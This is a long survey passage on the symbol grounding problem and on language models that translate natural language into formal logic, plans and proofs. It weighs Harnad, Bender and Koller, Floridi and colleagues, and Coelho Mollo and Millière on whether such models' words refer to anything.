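# Symbol grounding and the return of symbolic AI through language models that translate natural language into formal representations

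## Symbols, formal languages and the grounding problem

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's symbols, such as the words or formulas inside a computer, can have meaning for the system itself and not only for the people who read them. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). His target was symbolic AI, which works by applying explicit rules to explicit symbols. Symbolic AI dominated the field from the mid-1950s until about the mid-1990s, then lost ground to neural networks, which learn numerical patterns from data.

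Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have renewed researchers' interest in the symbol grounding problem. They can translate ordinary sentences into the logical formulas, plans and programs that symbolic AI needed and that people once had to write by hand. Researchers disagree about whether this is a return of symbolic AI and whether the symbols mean any more to the machine than they did before.

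### Formal languages and the programs that process them

A formal language has exact rules for which strings of symbols count as expressions and for what each expression means. Arithmetic notation and programming languages are familiar examples. English is not a formal language, because many English sentences have several meanings and speakers rely on context to choose among them.

First-order logic is the most widely used formal language for general statements. It has names for individual things, predicates for properties and relations ("is gray", "is on top of"), and variables such as x that can stand for anything. It also has connectives such as ∧ ("and"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if ... then"), and two quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is at least one"). In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) writes "big gray elephant" as ∃x (big(x)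 ∧ gray(x) ∧ elephant(x)). The formula is true exactly when at least one thing is big, gray and an elephant.

A small example from Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, runs as follows. Countries have borders, and Andorra is a country. Does Andorra have borders? In first-order logic this becomes:

- ∀x (Country(x) → HasBorders(x))
- Country(andorra)
- Question: HasBorders(andorra)?

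A solver, meaning a program that works out what follows from formulas or finds values that satisfy them, can answer by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. It adds ¬HasBorders(andorra) to the two premises, then replaces x with "andorra" in the first premise to get Country(andorra) → HasBorders(andorra). The second premise is Country(andorra), so HasBorders(andorra) follows. This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes. If the solver had found no contradiction, it could have assumed HasBorders(andorra) instead. If that had produced no contradiction either, the premises would have left the question open. In first-order logic generally, a solver can in principle find every conclusion that follows from the premises, but it may search forever when a conclusion doesn't follow.

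This procedure does not depend on what a country is. If we replace Country with P, HasBorders with Q and andorra with a, the solver follows the same steps and reaches the same answer. If someone had typed Country(everest), the solver would have returned that Everest has borders.

The solver also cannot detect a bad translation. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and do not all share one mother. The first sentence needs ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → KingOf(x, y)), with one x for everybody, and the second needs ∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x MotherOf(x, y)), with an x for each Swede. Anyone who knows about families picks the right reading without effort. If a translator used the king formula for mothers, a sound solver would derive that one woman is the mother of every Swede.

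Two other kinds of program matter as much as solvers. One is the planner, which finds a sequence of actions that leads from a formally described start to a formally described goal. Most planners take input written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), usually as two files. The domain file lists the predicates and the possible actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing sits on the block, and afterwards the hand holds the block and is no longer empty. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

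A proof assistant such as Lean, currently the best known, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language and rejects the proof if any step fails. This gives a very strong guarantee about the formal statement, but the proof assistant does not check whether that statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), lists solvers, theorem provers and PDDL planners among the tools to which a language model can now delegate reasoning. All three come from symbolic AI and related work in logic.

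### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, set out the theory behind symbolic AI in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They defined a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions made of symbols, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Any general-purpose computer comes close to fitting this definition. They hypothesised that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system (necessity), and that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence (sufficiency). They offered this as an empirical claim,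 comparable to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and allowed that it might be false.

Newell and Simon traced their idea to the logicians around 1900, who made progress by setting meaning aside and turning mathematics into a game with meaningless tokens. They then brought back something like meaning through a notion they called designation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The hypothesis therefore requires a tie between symbol and thing, but the definition does not explain how a system comes to have a tie to horses rather than to another expression in its own memory. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accordingly treats Harnad's problem as the natural objection to the hypothesis.

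SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1968, is a good example of the symbolic approach at its best. It took instructions in English, such as "Pick up a big red block", and carried them out in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes, the program needed rules for parsing sentences, for inferring new facts (such as where a block is after a move) and for how each action changes the world. It also needed axioms to exclude impossible readings, such as two blocks being in the same place at the same time. Winograd wrote all of these by hand, and he also programmed which features of the simulated objects "red" and "block" matched.

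### Hand-written knowledge and brittleness

Outside a blocks world, it was hard to supply enough rules. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as rules, did well in narrow fields. MYCIN, which advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists when people used it as intended. But John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't indicate when they have reached their limits. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. When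 a user entered the name of a bacterium discovered after MYCIN was completed, the program returned "unrecognized response".

MYCIN also avoided ordinary language almost entirely. It printed questions in English, but the doctor could answer only with single words or standard phrases. McCarthy had advocated programs with common sense since 1958, and in 1984 he reported that common sense had proved very difficult to formalize.

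The largest attempt to encode everyday knowledge by hand was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named two bottlenecks in building large intelligent programs: brittleness and the amount of human labour. To address both, they planned to spend a decade writing down a broad base of everyday knowledge, after which they expected adding more to get easier. They showed how much labour this could take with the sentence "Grebes have small wings" (grebes are water birds), for which they found six possible meanings, each needing its own formal relation. The wings might be small in absolute size, smaller than expected for a water bird, or smaller than expected from the grebe's other parts. They might also be small as a ratio to other water birds' wings, or as a ratio to the grebe's other parts. The sixth reading, which they chose, was that the wings are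 small relative to the body when compared with the same proportion in typical water birds.

Cyc was meant to know enough by the mid-1990s to go on learning by reading. Lenat (1995) recalled starting the work "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative". Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reports that the project produced about 30 million assertions, for $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, without the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting. Liu's verdict that the project failed is harsh, and in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described Cyc as a system that supports every conclusion with a full chain of reasoning that a person can audit. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) calls the Cyc effort impressive but notes that questions in natural language never quite match its precise symbolic concepts.

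Lenat and Marcus describe a further limit on symbolic systems, the speed of inference. Inference is far too slow in a logic expressive enough to state anything one can say in English, so most symbolic systems use a less expressive but faster logic. Lenat and Marcus credit Cyc with ways around this trade-off. Faster inference would not have helped with the grebes, though, because the difficulty there was translating the sentence into a formula.

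### Harnad's problem

Harnad thought the problem went deeper than a shortage of rules. He began his 1990 paper with a strict definition of a symbol system. Such a system consists of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, which explicit rules (themselves strings of tokens) combine and recombine purely according to shape. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable, so that people can read the tokens as standing for objects and states of affairs. Behaviour that merely fits a rule does not qualify. One can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the thermostat contains no expression of that rule.

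Under this definition, the interpretation comes from outside the system. Symbols in a computer, like words in a book, get their meaning from the people who read them. Harnad calls such meaning "parasitic". The grounding problem is how meaning could instead be intrinsic to the system.

The best-known illustration of the grounding problem is a dictionary. Suppose you had to learn Chinese using only a Chinese dictionary with definitions in Chinese. Looking up one unknown string of characters would lead only to other unknown strings, and you would never reach anything you understood. Harnad thought someone who already speaks English might manage this with difficulty, much as codebreakers recover ancient languages by drawing on their first language and life experience. He thought it impossible for a learner with no first language, who resembles a purely symbolic program. In a 1990 footnote, he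 added that it would be just as impossible for such a learner with the whole of Chinese literature to hand.

The dictionary example is related to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines following written rules for answering Chinese messages so well that outsiders take the replies for a native speaker's. He argued that such a system does not understand Chinese, and that adding cameras and microphones would not change this. Harnad asked the narrower question of what connects a symbol to its object, and was more hopeful about an answer.

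Defenders of the symbolic view, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world in the right way. Harnad agreed, but objected that this treats the connection as something to add at the end, when most of what needs explaining is how symbols pick out the objects they refer to. He also saw the brittleness of symbolic programs as a symptom of ungrounded symbols. A program may answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then give an answer that shows its rules allow a phone to disappear when someone hangs up and leaves the room. In Harnad's view, adding a rule about phones only relates symbols to more symbols, as a dictionary defines words with other words. This diagnosis is less secure than the dictionary argument, because the program could fail only because it lacks a rule that someone might have written. Lenat's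 bet on Cyc was that enough such rules would suffice.

### The remedy: symbols built up from the senses

Harnad's proposal starts from two human abilities, discrimination and identification. Discriminating means telling two horses apart and judging how alike they are, while identifying means calling a horse a horse and not a mule. Each ability needs its own kind of nonsymbolic inner representation.

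Discrimination depends on iconic representations, which are analog copies of what an object projects onto the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. The system compares two copies by, in effect, laying one over the other. Copies alone cannot support identification, because there are endlessly many of them and they blend into one another. To identify a horse, the system must filter the copies down to the features that reliably separate horses from anything one might mistake for a horse, which produces a categorical representation. Some categorical representations may be innate, but most come from experience.

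The name "horse" then attaches to the categorical representation, and such names are the system's elementary symbols. If a learner can already identify horses and stripes, the string "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes" gives "zebra" a meaning based on its parts, so the learner could recognise a zebra without having seen one before. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the filtering features from sensory copies paired with feedback about their names. The resulting hybrid has no symbolic level that could run on its own, because the manipulation of each symbol depends on the sensory features behind it as well as on its arbitrary shape.

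Harnad proposed testing whether such a system meets the formal definition of a symbol system and whether it can tell apart, name and describe everything in the world that its symbols stand for. On his account, the symbols of a system that passed both tests would have intrinsic meaning, though he granted that this would not guarantee subjective (felt) meaning.

This was a sketch, not a working system, and its main example is an easy one because "zebra" breaks down into two things one can see. "Democracy" does not break down this way, and Kennington places it near the abstract end of a continuum on which words depend more and more on other words for their definition. Kennington accepts the general view that children learn concrete words from contact with things and use them to learn the rest, but adds that it is still unclear how a machine should do the same.

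### How a language model differs from a symbol system

A language model learns to predict text instead of following a list of rules like SHRDLU's. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It uses the vectors of the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. During training, software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable in that context. Over billions of words, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

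Kennington explains the idea with an older, simpler method that marks which common words appear near a given word in a body of text. "Apricot" and "pineapple" both get marks for "boil", "large", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" both get marks for "arts", "data", "function" and "summarized". Comparing the marks groups the fruits together and separates them from the computing terms, even though nobody gave the program any information about fruit.

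Language models therefore differ from classical symbolic systems, in which the token for "red" could have had any shape. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a language model's vector for a word is not arbitrary in this way, since patterns of use have shaped it. But nobody can read off what a language model contains. SHRDLU had an axiom about two blocks in one place, which one could find and change, while a language model may handle blocks correctly without containing any such axiom. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) likewise contrasts Cyc with language models, which do very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world but hold that knowledge mostly implicitly. Such successes are also evidence against the "necessary" half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, judges that neural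 networks have weakened it, though nothing satisfactory has yet replaced it.

Harnad's 1990 paper gives reasons both for and against thinking that language models escape the grounding problem. It lists as an advantage of neural networks that they do not face the problem, because they are not symbol systems. But the networks in Harnad's scheme received sensory input from horses and stripes along with the names. A language model trained only on text receives the same kind of input as the dictionary learner, in far greater quantity, and the footnote about the whole of Chinese literature describes its situation fairly exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that an analogous difficulty arises for vectors, and call it the Vector Grounding Problem. Many current models also train on images, which complicates the comparison.

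When a language model writes Country(andorra) and passes it to a solver, the system again contains symbols of the traditional kind, with arbitrary shapes and explicit rules for their use.

### Three separate questions

The term "symbol grounding" is now used loosely. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) compares the traditional problem with reformulations by Luciano Floridi and Luc Steels, then adds another. For systems that translate language into formulas, three questions in particular tend to be confused with one another.

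Harnad asked whether the symbols mean anything to the system itself. For a solver working on its own, they fairly plainly do not, since replacing "andorra" with "a" changes nothing. Whether they do for language models is disputed. Much engineering can go ahead without an answer. Harnad wrote in 1990 that the problem, strictly speaking, concerns models of the mind, and that if symbols alone give all the performance one wants from a machine, there is no reason to demand that they have intrinsic meaning.

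**Does the formula express what the user meant?** If it does, it is a faithful formalization. The question is about the user's meaning, so it makes sense even for a system with no meanings of its own. The examples of the Swedes' mother and the grebe's wings both raise this question.

**Does the system apply its predicates correctly to things in the world?** Kennington observes that first-order logic does not determine when gray(x) is true for a given x. The answer has to come from a clerk, a database or a camera with an image classifier, and any of them can be wrong. For example, Country(everest) is a well-formed formula and may be exactly what the user meant to type, but it is false.

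Success on one of these does not carry over to the others. SHRDLU applied "red" and "block" without error in its simulated world because Winograd had programmed the match, but Harnad would still say that the words meant nothing to it. Harnad's behavioural test links meaning to correct application, since a system passes it by identifying the things its symbols refer to. Searle would not accept that link. Neither of them was asking about translation. A robot that never mistook a mule for a horse could still translate "Every Swede has a mother" into a formula that gives all Swedes the same mother.

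## The case that language models only borrow meaning from people

Most sceptics accept that language models write sensible text, but argue that its meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text and the people who interpret the output. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument for this view in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. In 2025 Harnad applied his own account of grounding to ChatGPT, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi and two co-authors expressed a similar view mathematically. Even if the sceptics are right, it does not obviously follow that a model's formulas are as suspect as its sentences.

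### Meaning as a link to something outside language

Bender and Koller (2020) base their argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) on two definitions. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between a form and something outside language, the speaker's intent. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i.

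Expressions also have a standing meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. A listener combines it with knowledge of the situation to work out the speaker's intent. If a photographer asks somebody to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realise that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat. The definition requires a link to something beyond words, but this need not be a physical object, since intents can concern abstract things such as bank accounts or file systems. For standing meanings, it could be a way of testing whether a sentence is true.

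Bender and Koller use "language model" for a system that learns only by predicting strings. Strings are form, so the training data never includes the communicative intents that forms are paired with. In their view, no amount of such data is enough to learn the pairing.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller's thought experiment starts with two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands. They find telegraphs connected by an undersea cable and begin to chat. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict B's replies accurately, and it notices that certain words appear in similar contexts. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

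O can answer A's small talk, because such messages serve mainly to keep company and the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks how B's attempt went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it cannot build one. It has seen B answer similar messages with praise, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because A assumes that a person with intentions wrote it. Finally, a bear chases A, who begs for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks. O has nothing useful to offer, and Bender and Koller write that it would fail the test at this point if A survived.

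Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable advice, partly because they have read far more than O. O has never seen a bear, and it has read only the messages of two people, who had perhaps never mentioned one. A model that has read millions of authors on bears, sticks and weapons has only the first handicap. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text would help, and answered that people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. That answer is weak, because O already generalises across words that occur in similar contexts and so does not need to memorise every case.

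The success of current models doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument either. The argument covers systems that learn from form alone, and developers now also train models on images and on people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from these additions to the extent that they carry information about what people intend. The strict argument therefore applies to fewer of today's models than people often assume.

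A second thought experiment gives the learner far more text than the octopus had. Imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a large code-sharing site, but with no examples of what any program does when it runs. Asked to execute a program, it should fail, since the meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs and the model has never seen either. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks which state, for instance, that a function should return 4 when given 2 and 2. They granted that a learner could get at meaning this way, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests, which would amount to partial grounding. That condition is doubtful, because a unit test is itself text, and a system that learns to predict the "4" has learned something about what the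 function returns, whether or not anybody told it what a test is.

### Harnad: an ungrounded source for grounded readers

In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) explains more fully what the models lack and why they do so well without it. The paper is a conversation with GPT-4, which Harnad repeatedly tells to stop agreeing with him, so its agreement adds no weight to his argument.

Harnad distinguishes two ways of connecting a word to its referent. In direct grounding, a learner finds out by trial and error which features matter. Someone shipwrecked on an island where only mushrooms grow, some of them toxic, has to learn by eating them which colours, shapes and smells mark the safe kinds. In indirect grounding, someone who already knows the distinguishing features describes them in words, as in Harnad's 1990 example of the zebra as a horse with stripes. This works only if the learner already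 knows what the words in the description refer to, so indirect grounding ultimately depends on direct grounding.

Research on dictionaries suggests how much direct grounding a language might need. Harnad and his co-workers treat a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define, and look for the smallest set of words from which one can reach all the others through definitions alone. That set has about 1,000 words. Many different sets of that size would work, and Harnad warns that none of them is simply the list of words a child must learn. On his account, a language model has not grounded even one such set, so it is no better off than the dictionary learner in his 1990 paper.

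The same reasoning explains why the models are useful. To learn from a definition, a person must already have grounded its words, but the teacher need not have. A textbook, for example, can teach people without understanding anything. A model can likewise explain a new category to a user whose own experience gives the words their referents, even though the model's words remain, as Harnad puts it, parasitic on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text.

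This doesn't explain why the models' output is as good as it is, and Harnad says he has only hunches. One is that everything people write, together with what they never write, has patterns too large for any person to see, and that these keep a model's output close to sensible statements. Another is based on how people learn categories. People who learn a hard category come to see its members as more alike and outsiders as more different. Neural networks show a similar shift in their internal representations, which might partly make up for the missing senses. A third draws on Noam Chomsky's conjecture that some rules of grammar are limits on what people can think. If so, human text would already exclude the unthinkable. Harnad tests none of these hunches. He expects such constraints to improve what a model writes without giving its words referents.

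### Floridi, Jia and Tohmé: circumvented, not solved

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. In the paper, the objects are sets and the arrows are relations, which can link one item to several others. Relations suit the subject because one question can lead to many prompts and one sentence can have many readings.

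They compare two ways a person with a question can arrive at a set of propositions about the world. In their framework, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

- On the human route, the person consults texts that people have written and interprets them.
- On the model route, the person writes a prompt, software splits it into tokens, a trained model produces a string, and the person interprets that string.

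For a person in situation h, the two routes yield the sets P_human(h) and P_AI(h). The model succeeds when P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that a well-informed reader of reliable texts would also have found everything the model yields. Suppose Alice asks for the main inputs to photosynthesis, and the texts list light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is a success, though incomplete. The answer "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a failure, which Floridi and colleagues call a hallucination. A refusal to answer always succeeds because it yields the empty set.

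The test measures whether texts support an answer, not whether the answer is true. If a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna answers a programming question, the answer fails even if the code is correct, because nothing in the company's support material backs it. A false answer is not a hallucination if the human route also yields it.

The diagram also has an arrow from people directly to the world, which stands for experience. The model route has no such arrow. When people write that snow is white, they or others have seen snow, handled it and been held accountable for their claims about it. Floridi and colleagues claim that the model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital of France. In their view, it only rearranges quotations, and a human reader turns the resulting string into a claim. They conclude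 that models do not solve the symbol grounding problem but circumvent it, by working on text whose authors had already solved it. Models, they argue, add nothing to that achievement and "can only subtract from it", by hallucinating.

The mathematics supports this conclusion less than it may appear to. The definitions of success and hallucination do not use the experience arrow, and removing it would leave every comparison between the two routes unchanged, since the human route also runs through texts. The case for circumvention rests on the prose argument about experience and responsibility, which the diagram illustrates. The claim about subtraction is close to true by definition, because the human set is the standard and anything a model yields beyond it is a failure. The paper leaves vague how much the idealised human reader could have worked out, so it is unclear whether a new and correct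 inference from existing texts would count as a failure.

*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) raises a related objection to a paper by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that compares human and machine thinking stage by stage. The objection is that the comparison credits the human with a body, a society and its institutions but reduces the machine to its text generator, so the premises already contain much of the gap that the analysis finds. Floridi and colleagues are open to the same charge. They count images, sensor readings and the results of a model's web searches as more human-made content, which leaves unclear what evidence could ever show that a machine had its own link to the world.

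Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, denies that the grounding problem arises for language models, and holds that it appears only if one assumes a questionable theory of meaning. Floridi and colleagues reply that people use models within practices of giving and asking for reasons, but that a model cannot take part in these practices because nobody can hold it responsible for what it asserts. They also consider the view that meaning lies in relations among concepts. They grant that models capture such relations, but add that in people these relations rest on experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, argue that some of a model's internal states may refer to things in the world.

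Harnad (2025) responded within the month in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*. He agrees that the models lack grounding but prefers to call what they do cheating, because they pass a conversational test with the help of a superhuman set of crib notes. Passing that way, he argues, explains nothing about how a mind works. He also finds the experience arrow "a pale abstraction". For him, grounding requires not only receiving input from things and naming them, but also being able to do the right thing with the right kind of thing and to learn from mistakes.

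This difference affects what would change their minds. Floridi and colleagues doubt that even robots with rich sensors have the necessary contact with the world, though they call the question contentious for future systems. Harnad, in *Vector Grounding?*, writes that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it". Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, have since put language models in control of simulated and real robot bodies.

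### Does a translator need to understand?

Even if a model's words mean something only to people, as the sceptics claim, the model may still be able to learn to translate a user's sentence into a formula for a solver. A formula is another string, so the task is to pair one form with another that a competent reader would give the same meaning. The octopus argument is that a system cannot learn meaning by studying form, which leaves open whether it can learn to get from one form to another.

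Bender and Koller come close to granting this. They exempt semantic parsing, the task of turning sentences into formal representations, from their argument because a system trained on sentences paired with their representations receives more than form. They allow that a network might learn "deep syntax" from form alone, such as a graph showing who did what to whom. They also discuss machine translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without paired examples. If these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, they write, it would follow from their argument that accurate translation does not require understanding.

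Harnad's account also supports the view that language models borrow meaning from people. He distinguishes content words, such as "cat", from function words, such as "if", which have uses but no referents. A system can learn function words from how they are distributed in text, and the logical structure of a formula comes largely from function words such as "every", "if" and "not". A language model can often turn the content words into predicates, such as "country" into Country, without knowing what a country is. The person reading the formula supplies the referent, as the reader of a textbook does.

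That division of labour is too simple, however, because the function words are the same in the sentences about the Swedes' king and the Swedes' mother, so they cannot determine which formula each sentence needs. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a distinction by Mahowald and colleagues between formal competence with language, in which language models often perform nearly as well as people, and functional competence, which requires a model of causes and of what people intend. Choosing between the two formulas requires functional competence.

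Borrowed knowledge is enough here, though, because people have written a great deal about monarchs and mothers. Current models can also infer some of what a speaker leaves unsaid. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when someone praises a colleague only for always being on time, the models can infer that the speaker may not think highly of that colleague. The same book describes the field as deeply divided over whether such a model understands anything, so researchers can agree on how well a model performs without agreeing on whether it understands.

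The sceptics' arguments do apply to translation when the text lacks necessary information. Suppose a shop gives seniors a discount. In the United States, "senior" can mean an older customer or a student in the final year. A model that writes ∀x (Senior(x) → Discount(x)) leaves the ambiguity to whoever fills in the database, while one that writes a condition on age must guess. Bender and Koller describe this gap between standing meaning and intent. A human translator who knew nothing about the shop would have the same problem, despite a lifetime of using grounded words. Both would need more information, which the user could type.

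Physical knowledge is a harder case. If A wanted a planner to work out how to build the new catapult, O would have to write the domain file, including how much weight the rope can hold and what happens when it slips. O could only guess these facts from descriptions of other devices. A person could pull on the rope to find out. Grounding in Harnad's sense would help a translator here because it can supply facts that nobody has written down.

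Floridi and colleagues list several sources of error in language models, including the splitting of text into tokens, gaps in the training data, ambiguous prompts and randomness in the output. Any of these can lead to a wrong formula, whether or not the model's words refer to anything. The paper also shows that a model given an ambiguous prompt is safe only if it limits itself to propositions that hold in every situation the prompt might have come from. For the discount rule, the model would have to ask or refuse unless the customer qualified under both readings. A translator that always returns a formula breaks this requirement whenever it settles on one reading of an unclear sentence.

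Passing the output to a solver also removes a safeguard that Harnad and Floridi et al. both assume. In their accounts, a person reads the model's output, gives it meaning, and so has a chance to notice errors. A solver works only on the form of the formula. If the model has translated "senior" as "final-year student", the solver's result will be that a pensioner who isn't enrolled anywhere doesn't qualify for the discount, and a shop assistant who sees only that result has no formula to check.

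## The case that language models' words refer to things

Those who reject the sceptics' conclusion have different reasons. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can make a model's internal states be about things in the world. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words keep the reference that people's use has given them. Piantadosi and Hill think that much of meaning does not depend on reference at all, and Gubelmann denies that language models face a grounding problem. A model could meet the requirements of one of these positions but not another.

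### Which kind of grounding matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding. With the word "dog" as the example, they are:

- Referential grounding connects the word to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as a stored image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
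- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by it.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts about dogs.

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Other kinds of grounding link one representation to another without explaining how any of them connects to the world. They raise the same objection to Harnad's own remedy, which attaches names to filtered copies of sensory input, because something must still make such a copy a copy of a horse. This is a little unfair to Harnad, because horses cause the copies, so his remedy already includes a link to horses. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

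### Content from causes and training history

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to explain reference without assuming meaning from the start, so they borrow two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things.

The first condition for representing something is a causal connection to it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and certain neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges in view activate them. This condition is not enough on its own, because every effect carries information about its cause, and a representation, unlike a mere correlation, can be right or wrong.

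The second condition, a history of selection, makes error possible. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals survive and reproduce. Likewise, edge-detecting neurons have the function of detecting edges because evolution preserved them for doing that. Some optical illusions make these neurons fire when there is no edge. In failing at their function, they misrepresent the scene.

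Language models meet the causal condition fairly easily. People who have dealt with the world wrote the training text, so the text carries information about the world. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, yet they can talk about it, and a language model would be talking about it on the same basis. Harnad's distinction between direct and indirect grounding suggests the objection that a person who reads about uranium has handled other metals, while a text-only model has handled nothing. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the models' complete dependence on human testimony is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't think it prevents reference.

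The selection condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. Their main argument concerns a later stage of training, in which judges compare two answers to the same question and software adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred one more probable. Suppose the judges rank answers only by factual accuracy. Which internal states survive this training then depends on whether the answers they help produce are true, and therefore on how the world is. On this account, the surviving states acquire the function of tracking the world. The model can still make mistakes, just as the neurons can.

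They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in some domains. Because there are far more possible descriptions than situations, a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their example is a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello, which learned to encode the state of the board and use it to predict moves. They expect prediction to be enough mainly where strict rules generate the text, as in games.

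Grindrod (2024) objected that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure like preference training determined whether a model's words refer, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model's output is and whether its words refer are separate questions. An edge-detecting neuron is simple but still represents edges. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, asked how a language model differs from an industrial controller that engineers tune until it works. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account seems to imply that the controller's states may have content too. This is less absurd than it sounds, because they don't claim that having content amounts to understanding.

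A more serious difficulty is that judges reward answers they believe to be accurate, so an internal state that tracks what judges will accept does as well as one that tracks the truth, and better wherever the judges are wrong. The training history does not obviously determine which of the two it produced. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for something similar when they suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or fully "alien", meaning that they don't match human concepts. This would matter in practice for a system that translates language into formulas, because the state behind "senior" might track something that only partly overlaps with being an older customer.

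*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects the appeal to training history and proposes that a system's function comes from what people design, deploy or use it for. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training rewarded something else. Its parts get their functions by contributing to the whole, whether or not any engineer knows about them. Roman concrete, for example, lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. On this view, the minerals had that function even though the Romans didn't know about it. The proposal suits researchers who study the insides of models, since they usually want to explain how a model does its present job. However, it makes content depend on human purposes, so that content is closer to the borrowed meaning that Harnad described.

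The two accounts differ on a thought experiment called Swamp LLM, in which an untrained model's randomly set weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two models would behave identically. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the untrained model's states represent nothing, although even brief further training would begin to change that. If function comes from deployment, the untrained model's states could represent things as soon as somebody used it.

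On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, neither talking to a model nor inspecting its numbers could settle whether its words refer. Developers can partly overcome this because they know how they trained their models. It is harder to show that training preserved a particular state because that state carried information about a particular thing. Researchers would have to find the state, compare it before and after preference training, and check whether it follows the facts or the judges' opinions where the two differ.

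### Why images and bodies do not settle it

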